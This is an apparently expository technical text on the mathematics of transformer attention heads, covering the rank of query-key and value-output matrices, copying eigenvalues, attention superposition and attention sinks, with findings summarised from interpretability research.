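In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) counted how many singular directions account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, for both W_QK and the attention scores it produces, in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the typical head, W_QK needed 38 to 75 directions out of 64 or 128, depending on the model, while the scores on 256-token passages needed only 2 to 11. Lee calls the spectrum of the weights flat, which is a little strong, since a perfectly even spectrum would need 58 or 116 directions. The difference between weights and scores is still large. Lee's explanation is that a head can compare positions in many ways, but any one passage of text requires only a few of them.

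The discarded directions still matter somewhat. When Lee kept only the 10 strongest components of the scores, the attention weights for a destination changed by a total of 0.31 to 0.46 on average, out of a possible 2. Lee leaves open how much the head's output would change, because that also depends on the values. None of these studies gives the effective rank of one head's writes on real text, which could be well below 64 or 128 even where W_OV has full rank.

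### What narrow heads cost a model

The bound on the rank of W_OV limits how much information a head can move between two positions. In GPT-2 small, each head can carry only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a layer would need all 12 of its heads to attend to the same position to copy the whole stream vector from it. No head would be left to copy separate information from other positions.

The best-known theorem about narrow heads concerns the attention pattern and doesn't involve W_V or W_O. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) asked whether a head can produce any n × n table of positive softmax weights. Their theorem covers attention without a causal mask, where queries and keys have the same dimension d as the stream vectors. If d ≥ n and the n stream vectors are linearly independent, every such table has matrices W_Q and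 W_K that produce it. If d < n, no such matrices exist for some combinations of inputs and tables.

In the positive half of the proof, the stream vectors are linearly independent, so W_Q and W_K can be chosen to give any table of scores. Setting each score to √d times the logarithm of the desired weight makes the softmax return exactly that weight. The negative half uses a counterexample with d = 1 and two positions, whose stream values are 1 and 0. The query at the second position is zero for every W_Q, so both scores there are zero and the weights must be 1/2 and 1/2, which means no head can produce weights of 3/4 and 1/4 there.

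A narrow head's attention pattern can have high rank, despite the name "low-rank bottleneck". Suppose a head with d_head = 1 has scores (0, 0) at one destination and (0, 1) at another. The score matrix has rank 1, but the exponentials, (1, 1) and (1, 2.718), form a matrix of rank 2. The logarithm of each attention weight equals its score minus a constant for that destination, so without a mask the matrix of log weights has rank at most d_head + 1.

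Bhojanapalli and colleagues linked the theorem to results from BERT-large, a 2018 language model with a width of 1,024. When they raised the number of heads from 8 to 32 while keeping the model at 336 million parameters, the head dimension fell from 128 to 32, and the score on a question-answering test fell slightly, from 90.89 to 90.45. Increasing the head dimension of a smaller model from 32 to 256 raised the score from 88.53 to 90.33, but it also increased the parameter count from 130 to 218 million, so the gain may not come from head dimension alone.

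Their remedy was to make the head dimension equal to the length of the text, which was 128 tokens for most of BERT's training. Texts are now far longer, and one of 262,144 tokens would require a head dimension of 262,144. Models work without such wide heads partly because they don't need every possible attention pattern. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a 2021 proof by Likhosherstov and colleagues about sparse patterns, in which each position attends to just a few others. For a fixed error, the dimension these patterns need grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

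Some tasks need wide heads. Scoring the similarity of two stream vectors by their plain dot product, for example, requires W_QK to be the identity matrix, which has full rank. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers across a range of sizes failed at in-context regression, where a model must infer a numerical rule from examples in its input, unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. In *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) constructed a function that a single full-rank head can represent for texts of any length, but that low-rank heads in one layer can't approximate unless their number grows exponentially with the embedding dimension. For short texts, adding layers removes the difficulty. Both results come from artificial tasks, and Lee's measurements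 suggest that scoring ordinary passages takes far fewer dimensions.

The most direct test on language models comes from *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, October 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided their attention parameters among heads. One layer in four attended to the whole text, and the head dimension varied only in those layers. Training used 100 billion tokens, then 8 billion more in texts of 262,144 tokens. The researchers then tested the models on 13 retrieval tasks, such as finding a planted sentence, at seven lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. Two further models used one width for queries and keys and another for values, which took slightly more parameters. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over three training runs, on a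 scale from 0 to 100.

| Query and key dimension | Value dimension | Heads per layer | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 31.25 ± 7.75 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 35.46 ± 3.60 |
| 512 | 512 | 4 | 41.21 ± 5.86 |
| 512 | 128 | 8 | 37.78 ± 4.15 |
| 128 | 512 | 8 | 31.28 ± 2.61 |

Wider heads did better on average, but the result is uncertain because there were only three runs and their scores varied widely. The gap of about 10 points between dimensions 128 and 512 is only 1.8 times its standard error. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same trend, scoring 35.93, 36.72 and 50.93 for the three dimensions, with one run each. The training loss barely changed with head dimension, and after fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter models also scored about the same on short tasks. A model can therefore be worse at long-range retrieval than another with a similar average loss.

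The last two rows of the table are relevant to the rank of W_OV. Widening only the values from 128 to 512 quadruples the bound on that rank, but the score didn't change. Widening only the queries and keys raises the bound on the rank of W_QK, and the score rose by 6.5 points. Tokui and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow queries and keys are the bottleneck, since wide values help little if the head can't find the right position. But both of these models have 8 heads, while the 128-wide model has 16, so having fewer separate attention patterns could have cancelled a benefit from wider values. Among models with 512-wide queries and keys, the one with 512-wide values scored 3.4 points higher than the one with 128-wide values.

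Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-text stage of training with all query, key, value and output matrices frozen, so each head's W_OV and the subspace it could write to did not change. Scores changed by −0.01, 3.97 and 7.35 points during this stage for head dimensions 128, 256 and 512. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points in each case. Most of the advantage of wider heads at this stage therefore came from changes in other parts of the model, such as the embeddings and MLPs, which supply the vectors that the heads read.

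## What a head's value-output matrix reads and writes

The rank of W_OV limits how many directions a head can copy from the stream, but two heads of the same rank can copy entirely different things. The singular value decomposition lists the directions one by one:

W_OV = sum over k of σ_k a_k b_kᵀ, for k = 1 to d_head

Putting this into the formula for the write gives

h_i = sum over k of σ_k · (sum over j ≤ i of A_ij (b_k · x_j)) · a_k

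For each k, the head takes every source vector's component along the read direction b_k and averages these numbers using the attention weights. It then multiplies the average by the gain σ_k and adds the result to the destination along the write direction a_k. A head in GPT-2 small therefore has 64 channels that carry one number each, and all 64 use the same attention weights. The toy head has a single channel, which reads along (1, 0, 0), doubles the number and writes it along (0, 0, 1).

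Unlike value coordinates, these pairs stay the same however W_OV is factored. But the decomposition makes the read directions perpendicular to one another, and the write directions perpendicular to one another. There is no particular reason to expect this of a trained model's features, which are directions in the stream that each represent one property of the text, such as "this word is plural".

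Suppose a head in a two-dimensional stream copies two features. It reads the first along (1, 0) and writes it along (1, 0), and reads the second along (0.6, 0.8) and writes it along (0, 1). Its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first singular pair reads along (0.894, 0.447), halfway between the two features, and writes along (0.707, 0.707) with a gain of 1.265. The second pair reads along the difference between the features and has a gain of 0.632. Together the two pairs reproduce the matrix exactly, but neither pair corresponds to a single feature.

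### A table from tokens to tokens

The directions in the stream that a head reads and writes have no labels, but in a model with one attention layer, the product W_U W_OV W_E from the formula for the logits connects them to tokens. It has one column for every source token and one row for every next token. Each entry is the amount the head adds to that next token's logit when it attends only to that source token.

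Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each head's table had about 2.5 billion entries. They searched for the largest entries and combined them with a similar table for the attention scores. This produced a list of what they call skip-trigrams, each made up of a source token, a later destination token and the next token that the head makes more likely. One example is "Israel", then "K", then "nes", where the last two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

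Most of the large entries involved copying, in which a source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Some heads partly specialised in words that the tokenizer splits. For example, " Ralph" is one token when it includes the leading space, but at the start of a paragraph the name is split into "R" and "alph". Such a head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely.

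A small entry in the table doesn't show that the model lacks an association, because another head may already supply it. In deeper models, the table also omits what earlier layers have written to the source vector x_j, since it covers only the part that comes directly from the token's embedding. For these models, researchers describe W_OV in terms of features instead of tokens, often with features from a sparse autoencoder.

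Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing a head's attention patterns and finding the features that contribute most to its scores and writes. They apply it to heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to its write came from a feature for "the current token is a line break", which the head turned into a feature for "say a line break". The head located the line break by matching the vowel sounds of the two words, but its write simply copied the line break.

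### The eigenvalue test for copying

Looking through billions of entries is slow, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would identify copying heads, and they used eigenvalues to get it. A nonzero vector v is an eigenvector of a square matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. This means M only scales v, reversing its direction if λ is negative.

A positive eigenvalue of the table M = W_U W_OV W_E means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. The combination usually has both positive and negative entries. For example, singular words might have positive entries and plural words negative ones, with each group raising its own logits and lowering the other's. A negative eigenvalue means that a combination lowers its own logits, as when tokens make themselves less likely.

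The table has 2.5 billion entries, but we can compute its non-zero eigenvalues from a much smaller matrix. AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues whenever both products exist, so the table's non-zero eigenvalues are those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which has only d_head rows and columns.

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues saw this distribution in their model before training. After training, many heads had mainly positive eigenvalues, and 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model counted as significantly copying. Inspecting the tables by hand gave the same result.

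The test uses the whole product because W_OV alone can be misleading. The toy head's W_OV has a singular value of 2, but all its eigenvalues are zero because it reads one coordinate and writes to another. Suppose the embedding represents the token "road" by (1, 0, 0) and the unembedding computes the logit of "road" from the third coordinate. Attending to "road" then adds 2 to the logit of "road", so the head copies the token even though W_OV has no positive eigenvalue.

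Even for the whole product, positive eigenvalues don't prove that attending to a token always raises that token's logit. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. But its first column is (−1, 3), so attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 3.

This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are only about 11 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), equals 3 times the first eigenvector minus the second. The matrix leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and doubles the second, so it maps the token to 3 × (1, −1) − 2 × (2, −3) = (−1, 3). The first coordinate becomes negative because doubling the second term changes it from 3 − 2 to 3 − 4. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, two positive eigenvalues would guarantee that each token had a positive effect on itself.

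The test does guarantee copying on average, because the eigenvalues add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is one token's effect on its own logit. In the example, the eigenvalues 1 and 2 and the diagonal entries −1 and 4 both add up to 3. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal directly, and considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. They found that these measures gave similar results, but didn't regard any of them as a complete definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms without repeating any token.

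The eigenvalues of W_OV itself can point to heads that delete information from the residual stream. Suppose W_OV has an eigenvalue of −1 for a direction v, and the head attends only to the current position. If the stream at that position has a component of 5 along v, the head writes −5 along v, which cancels it. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspect of deletion have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token.

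### Splitting one head into singular directions

All of these methods treat a head as one unit, but its 64 or 128 channels could serve unrelated purposes. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi examine whether they do in *Beyond Components* (2025). They start from a 2024 paper by Merullo and colleagues, which they credit with showing that heads communicate through specific singular directions in the residual stream.

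Ahmad and colleagues decomposed W_QK and W_OV for every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. For W_OV and the MLPs, a direction with a mask of 1 received activations from the real prompt, while one with a mask of 0 received activations from a corrupted prompt, a slightly changed version with a different answer. For W_QK, the mask scaled the direction down. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the masks to preserve its predictions with as few directions as possible.

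The masking experiment covered three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" and should continue with "Jerry". In the greater-than task, it should give a number larger than an earlier one, and in the pronoun task, it should give "he" or "she". The KL divergence in the table measures how far the masked model's probabilities were from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference.

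| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues call the performance loss minimal, which is fair for pronouns but less so for indirect objects, where accuracy fell by nine points. The exact-match score on the greater-than task was low, but exact match is a strict test there because several numbers can be correct.

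The trained masks preserved the predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. An analyst who examines only a head's first few singular pairs may therefore miss the ones that matter for a task.

Ahmad and colleagues then described three singular directions of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), which earlier research had classed as a "name mover" because it copies the correct name to the end of the sentence. The first direction gave very high values to the first token of a text and negligible or negative values to the rest. The seventh separated names, which averaged +3.52, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which averaged −4.44. The twenty-eighth also gave high values to names, often higher at the first mention; "Kevin" fell from 5.22 to 2.07 when it appeared again.

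These labels rest mostly on which tokens scored high. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match separate functions, and that they have not fully established what each direction causes. Two of the three directions respond to names, and these could be two functions or perpendicular mixtures of the model's own features, as in the two-dimensional example above. The pronoun task offers more direct evidence, because changing the strength of fixed directions that favoured "he" or "she" flipped the model's predictions every time.

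### Units spread over several heads

A head can contain several functions, and a single function can also be spread across several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with MLPs that represent more features than they have neurons. It lets a layer produce attention patterns that no single head has.

For example, suppose two heads read the same number from each source position and write it along the same direction, one with a gain of 1 and the other with a gain of −0.2. The first head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives each a weight of 0.5. Together they write 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the first position's number and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 times the second's. A single softmax head can't give a position zero weight, because softmax weights are always positive.

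He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to recover such units by training a replacement for each attention layer. They call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Every unit has a one-dimensional value-output map, so it reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o:

z_i = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij (w_v · x_j)

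write at position i = z_i w_o

The replacement layer was trained to reproduce the original layer's output using only the units with the largest z_i at each position. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced 32 heads, with 128 active at a time. In both cases, the replacement had eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

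Some of the units were narrower versions of known heads, such as induction heads. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found separate induction units for "you", for "ve" and for last names. The "you" unit was split almost equally between two original heads. By their count, most units were concentrated in one head, and about 25% were spread over several.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the units for arithmetic carried partial information about a number. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carried information about the first number to the last position. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

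When He and colleagues automatically scored how easy the Pythia units were to explain, the scores were comparable to those for sparse autoencoder features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa did better in 6, did worse in 3 and tied in 15.

The one-dimensional units aren't fully independent. He and colleagues also tried to shrink the query-key dimension, but performance dropped, so they kept it at 64 or 128 and made groups of that many units share one query-key matrix. A group therefore looks much like an ordinary head, except that only some of its channels are active at a time. Most units were never active, and the method can't detect a function that spans several layers.

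*Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, addresses the same question. The team asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They trained "multi-token transcoders" on an 18-layer model. Such a transcoder detects features at the source positions, moves them using combinations of the original heads' attention patterns, and decodes them at the destination. Each of its 100,000 features has its own fixed combination, which can include negative weights.

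For comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature had to use a single head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked less coherent and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Some disadvantage was expected because the single-head version is a special case of the unrestricted one, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. They called the result a moderate update towards attention superposition.

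They also tried to find how many dimensions a feature naturally moves. A skip-trigram needs one dimension, while an induction head that copies any word needs many, so they expected two distinct kinds of feature. They grouped features that used similar combinations of heads, since such features share an attention pattern and differ only in what they move. The groups ranged smoothly from small to large, with no gap between narrow and broad functions. Lorsa's many induction units may therefore be parts of a broader function, since Lorsa allows only one dimension per unit.

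Layers may not be natural boundaries either. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers with clear induction heads, separately and together. To reach the same error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

### Do the heads in a layer share subspaces?

When several heads carry out one function, they could all move the same information, or each could move a different part. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each layer has six heads of dimension 128, and the residual stream is 768 wide.

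The method writes each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. Training favours pieces that are rarely needed. It also requires the model to keep working when any combination of the pieces it doesn't need for a given input is switched off, including combinations the training procedure chooses to do as much damage as possible. A single piece of an attention matrix can extend over all the heads in its layer, and most pieces did.

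Head 1 in layer 1 (counting from 0) gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token. This behaviour came mainly from one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both of which had substantial weight in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong.

The decomposition is approximate. With just the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. This error matters less for the comparison of subspaces, which uses the model's original W_OV matrices.

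They formed two matrices for each head:

M_read = W_OVᵀ W_OV = sum over k of σ_k² b_k b_kᵀ

M_write = W_OV W_OVᵀ = sum over k of σ_k² a_k a_kᵀ

The similarity of two heads is the cosine between their matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. It is 0 if the heads share no directions, and 1 if they use the same directions with the same relative gains. Two random heads have an expected similarity of about

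d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128/897 ≈ 0.143

As in Llama-3.1-8B, the heads together have exactly enough dimensions for completely separate subspaces.

Two heads can have identical read and write subspaces but map between them differently. If one head copies b_1 to a_1 and b_2 to a_2, while another copies b_1 to a_2 and b_2 to a_1, their read and write subspace similarities are both 1, but the cosine between their W_OV matrices is 0. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the W_OV matrices as well. They also gave more weight to directions in which the stream varies more, and recalculated the random baseline by simulation.

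Among the five heads that attended to previous tokens, the read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, while the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. They suggest that each head reads different information from recent tokens, so that together the heads can move more information than one head could. They describe the write subspaces as slightly less distinct but still largely different between heads.

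This can be consistent with the intuition of Wang and colleagues that overlap between heads helps explain the 60% effective rank of an attention layer's total output, because even random subspaces overlap. A rough calculation shows how much this random overlap matters. If the full output matrix of Llama-3.1-8B had random entries, and the results of its heads varied equally in every direction, the known distribution of singular values for a large random square matrix would give an effective rank of about 80% of the width.

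Chance overlap could thus account for about half of the shortfall, even if heads have no tendency to share subspaces. A random square matrix also has many singular values close to zero, which would fit the steep drop that Wang and colleagues traced to the output matrix. Uneven variation in the heads' results lowers the effective rank further. Bushnaq and colleagues measured only one layer of a very small model, so it remains unclear whether trained heads in large models overlap more than random ones.

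### What a head does outside the test task

Researchers often name a head after the task on which they first studied it. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The warning applies to the labels for head 9.6, because Ahmad and colleagues chose its directions using masks trained on one kind of sentence. The eigenvalue test doesn't depend on which prompts are chosen, but it covers only the case where a head reads embeddings and writes straight to the logits.

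One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for helping to compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two other behaviours. The head attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into those two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and writes formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which made Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. This description was still incomplete, because the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

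Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, helping the model repeat content it has marked as relevant.

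The researchers only partly understood a third head. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city wrongly included. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the wrong city than to any of the correct ones. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, for instance, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia to that position, so the token alone did not explain the attention. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

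In both the poetry head and the answer-selection head, the value-output matrix copied what was at the attended position, either a line break or the letter of an answer. Explaining why each head attended to that position was harder, and Jermyn and colleagues also regard this as the main unsolved problem in understanding attention.

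## How the attention pattern makes the write depend on the input

W_OV is the same for every text, but the head computes a new attention pattern for each one and so applies a different linear map.

Changing the destination's own vector is enough to change the write. In the toy head, the query at position 3 is the third coordinate of x_3. Only that number varies in the table, while the three values stay at 2, −2 and 0.

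| Query at position 3 | Weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 | Third coordinate of the write |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 |

The same sources produce writes of opposite sign, depending on the destination.

### From scores to weights

The singular value decomposition shows what a score can respond to. If W_QK is the sum of the pieces σ_k a_k b_kᵀ, then

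s_ij = sum over k of σ_k (a_k · x_i)(b_k · x_j) / √d_head

Each term multiplies one number read from the destination by one number read from the source. If a_k picked out pronouns and b_k picked out singular nouns, the term would raise the score only where the destination is a pronoun and the source is an earlier singular noun.

Adding the same term to the score of every source doesn't change the attention pattern, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. This makes scores hard to compare across destinations, since a score of 5 may be the highest for one destination and the lowest for another. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem when searching their tables for large entries, and found no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

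The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores:

A_ij / A_ik = exp(s_ij − s_ik)

A source whose attention score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight, and one whose score is 5 higher gets 148 times as much. The weight also depends on the number of other sources. A source gets a weight of 0.94 if 10 others each score 5 lower, but only 0.015 if 10,000 do. Every token in the text can therefore affect how much the head takes from any one source.

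### What an average can't do

The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so the write is a weighted average of the vectors u_j. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. The write therefore always lies in the convex hull of the u_j, and the attention scores determine where.

In the example from the first section, the three sources supply u_1 = (1, 0, 1), u_2 = (0, 2, 0) and u_3 = (1, 2, 1). The shortest vector in their triangle is (0.667, 0.667, 0.667), with length 1.155, so no choice of W_Q and W_K could make the head write a shorter vector on this text.

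A head also can't add information from a source to one destination and subtract it from another. Any minus sign has to come from W_OV, which maps a source the same way for every destination.

These limits are a problem when a text contains nothing relevant to a head. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the head still writes a weighted average of the vectors u_j. This average is close to zero only if the weighted vectors cancel, or if nearly all the weight is on a source whose u_j is close to zero.

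### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained models concentrate their attention on one position, usually the first token of the text, almost regardless of what the text is about. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sink tokens consistently have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. In BERT, for example, heads gave a large share of their weight to a separator token whose value vector was near zero. The survey also describes a modified softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. This change reduced the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

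A head that writes almost nothing while resting on one position needs a small value there. Suppose the sink s gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, no u_j is longer than V, and the write is no longer than δ. The other sources contribute at most εV, so the sink contributes at most δ + εV, and

|u_s| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. With ε = 0.1, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sink's vector can't be longer than 0.167.

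A sink gives the head an off switch. If the first position is the sink and u_1 is roughly zero, then

h_i ≈ (1 − A_i1) × (sum over j from 2 to i of Ã_ij u_j)

Here Ã_ij is the weight that source j would get if the softmax left out the first position. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form and calls the sink's weight an implicit gating factor. The differences among the ordinary scores determine what the head writes, and the overall level of those scores relative to the sink's score determines how much it writes.

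For example, suppose the sink has a score of 5 and two ordinary sources have scores of 1 and 0. The sink gets a weight of 0.976, so the head writes only 0.024 times the weighted average of the other two. If both ordinary scores rise by 6, that factor rises to 0.910. The average stays the same, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) collects examples from earlier research. A head in Gemma 7B is active when it processes an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. A head in Llama 2-7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates its attention on the first position on Wikipedia text.

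Ran-Milo then proves that a simplified version of this behaviour requires a sink. In the task, each sequence starts with a beginning-of-text token and contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Any single softmax head that solves this task with a small enough error must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, except on rare inputs.

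The proof is by contradiction. If the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, its value matrix would have to map those tokens close to zero. But the head uses the same matrix to compute the average at the trigger position, where its output must depend on the tokens' contents, so it would fail there.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer has a sink at some position. The result also concerns one artificial task and the worst error on any input, so it doesn't establish that every sink in a language model is necessary. But a comparison with another kind of attention supports the explanation. A head that replaces negative scores with zero and skips the normalisation can set all its weights to zero. Ran-Milo shows that such a head can solve the task without a sink, and the trained versions didn't develop one.

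### When a sink carries information

A column of high weights in an attention pattern doesn't prove that the head is idle. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to pick out one token and add a rotated copy of it to every position. One layer learned to attend almost entirely to the chosen token. This pattern looks like a sink, but the value vectors at that token were as long as those of other tokens. The layer broadcast one vector to the whole sequence, so its writes varied along roughly one direction.

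Both kinds of sink appear in DINOv2, a family of transformers that process images. In the early and middle layers, many sinks have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks have value vectors of normal length, and the head writes nearly the same vector at every position.

To check this reading, the researchers changed the sinks' values and measured the effect on the model's final layer. For the first kind of sink, setting the value to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary value was disruptive. For the second kind, removing the sink's contribution mattered. These image models let every position attend to every other, so the proportions in language models could be quite different.

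### Reading weights together with lengths

Because of sinks, a plot of attention weights alone can mislead readers about how much each token contributes. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and "road" a weight of 0.1, and their vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2 before weighting. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "road" one of length 0.2, so the first token's contribution is less than a quarter as long even though its weight is nine times as large.

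This is the reason for multiplying each weight by the length of u_j, as an earlier section described. The products also limit the size of the write:

|h_i| ≤ sum over j of A_ij |u_j|

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality, with value vectors in place of u_j, to explain why a head that attends to tokens with short value vectors leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

The length of u_j can't be inferred from the length of the stream vector x_j. In many models, the first token's stream vector grows extremely long, which researchers call a massive activation. Layer normalisation removes this length before a head reads the stream, so the token can still have one of the shortest values.

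Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, trace these long vectors to training. The attention weights also carry the training signal backwards. If g_i is the gradient at the head's result r_i, then the gradient at a source's value is

gradient at v_j = sum over i ≥ j of A_ij g_i

A sink receives gradient from almost every later position. In six models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and GLM, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. A longer stream vector weakens the gradient that passes back through layer normalisation, so Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn long vectors to limit this gradient. When they trained models with weaker gradients on the value path, the sinks remained but the massive activations shrank substantially.

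Weighting by length also doesn't account for cancellation between contributions. At position 2 of the toy head, each product is 1, but the two contributions sum to zero, so the head writes nothing.

### One pattern for everything a head moves

All the channels of a head use the same weights. The "keep ... in bay" errors in one-layer models come from this restriction. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's effect on a source a, a destination b and a next token c as a product:

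f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) × f_2(a, c)

The first factor is the attention weight and the second comes from W_OV. Take "keep" as the source, and suppose that attending to it fully would add 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". If "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.4, the head adds these amounts:

| Destination | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| "at" | 1.2 | 0.8 |

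The rows are multiples of each other, so the table has rank 1. Changing the attention weights rescales the rows but can't make the head raise "mind" more than "bay" after "in" and "bay" more than "mind" after "at". The direct path from the current token to the prediction could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" appeared earlier. Two heads can solve the problem if one attends to "keep" from "in" and raises "mind", while the other attends to "keep" from "at" and raises "bay".

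*Compositional Attention* (2021) describes this limit as a rigid pairing of search, which selects a source, with retrieval, which extracts something from it. Suppose a model must find the same object in two situations but report its colour in one and its shape in the other. With a separate head for each property, it has to learn the search twice. The paper's design lets the model choose a retrieval for each search. This design outperformed standard attention on various tasks, including some that differed from the training data.

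### Two meanings of "linear"

A softmax head is linear in its values once the attention weights are given:

r_i = (sum over j ≤ i of exp(q_i · k_j / √d_head) v_j) / (sum over j ≤ i of exp(q_i · k_j / √d_head))

"Linear attention" is the name of a different design. In its simplest form it drops the softmax and uses the dot products themselves as weights:

r_i = sum over j ≤ i of (k_j · q_i) v_j = (sum over j ≤ i of v_j k_jᵀ) q_i = C_i q_i

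In linear attention, the head multiplies the query by a matrix C_i, which has d_head rows and columns and is built from the keys and values of the text so far. Each new token only requires adding v_i k_iᵀ to this matrix, so the total work grows in proportion to the text's length. It grows with the square of the length in a softmax head, which compares each query with every earlier key.

Linear attention is linear in the query but not in the residual stream vectors. Without layer normalisation, doubling every stream vector doubles the queries, keys and values, which multiplies the output by eight. The attention weights can also be negative or all zero, so the output need not stay within the range of the value vectors, as an average would.

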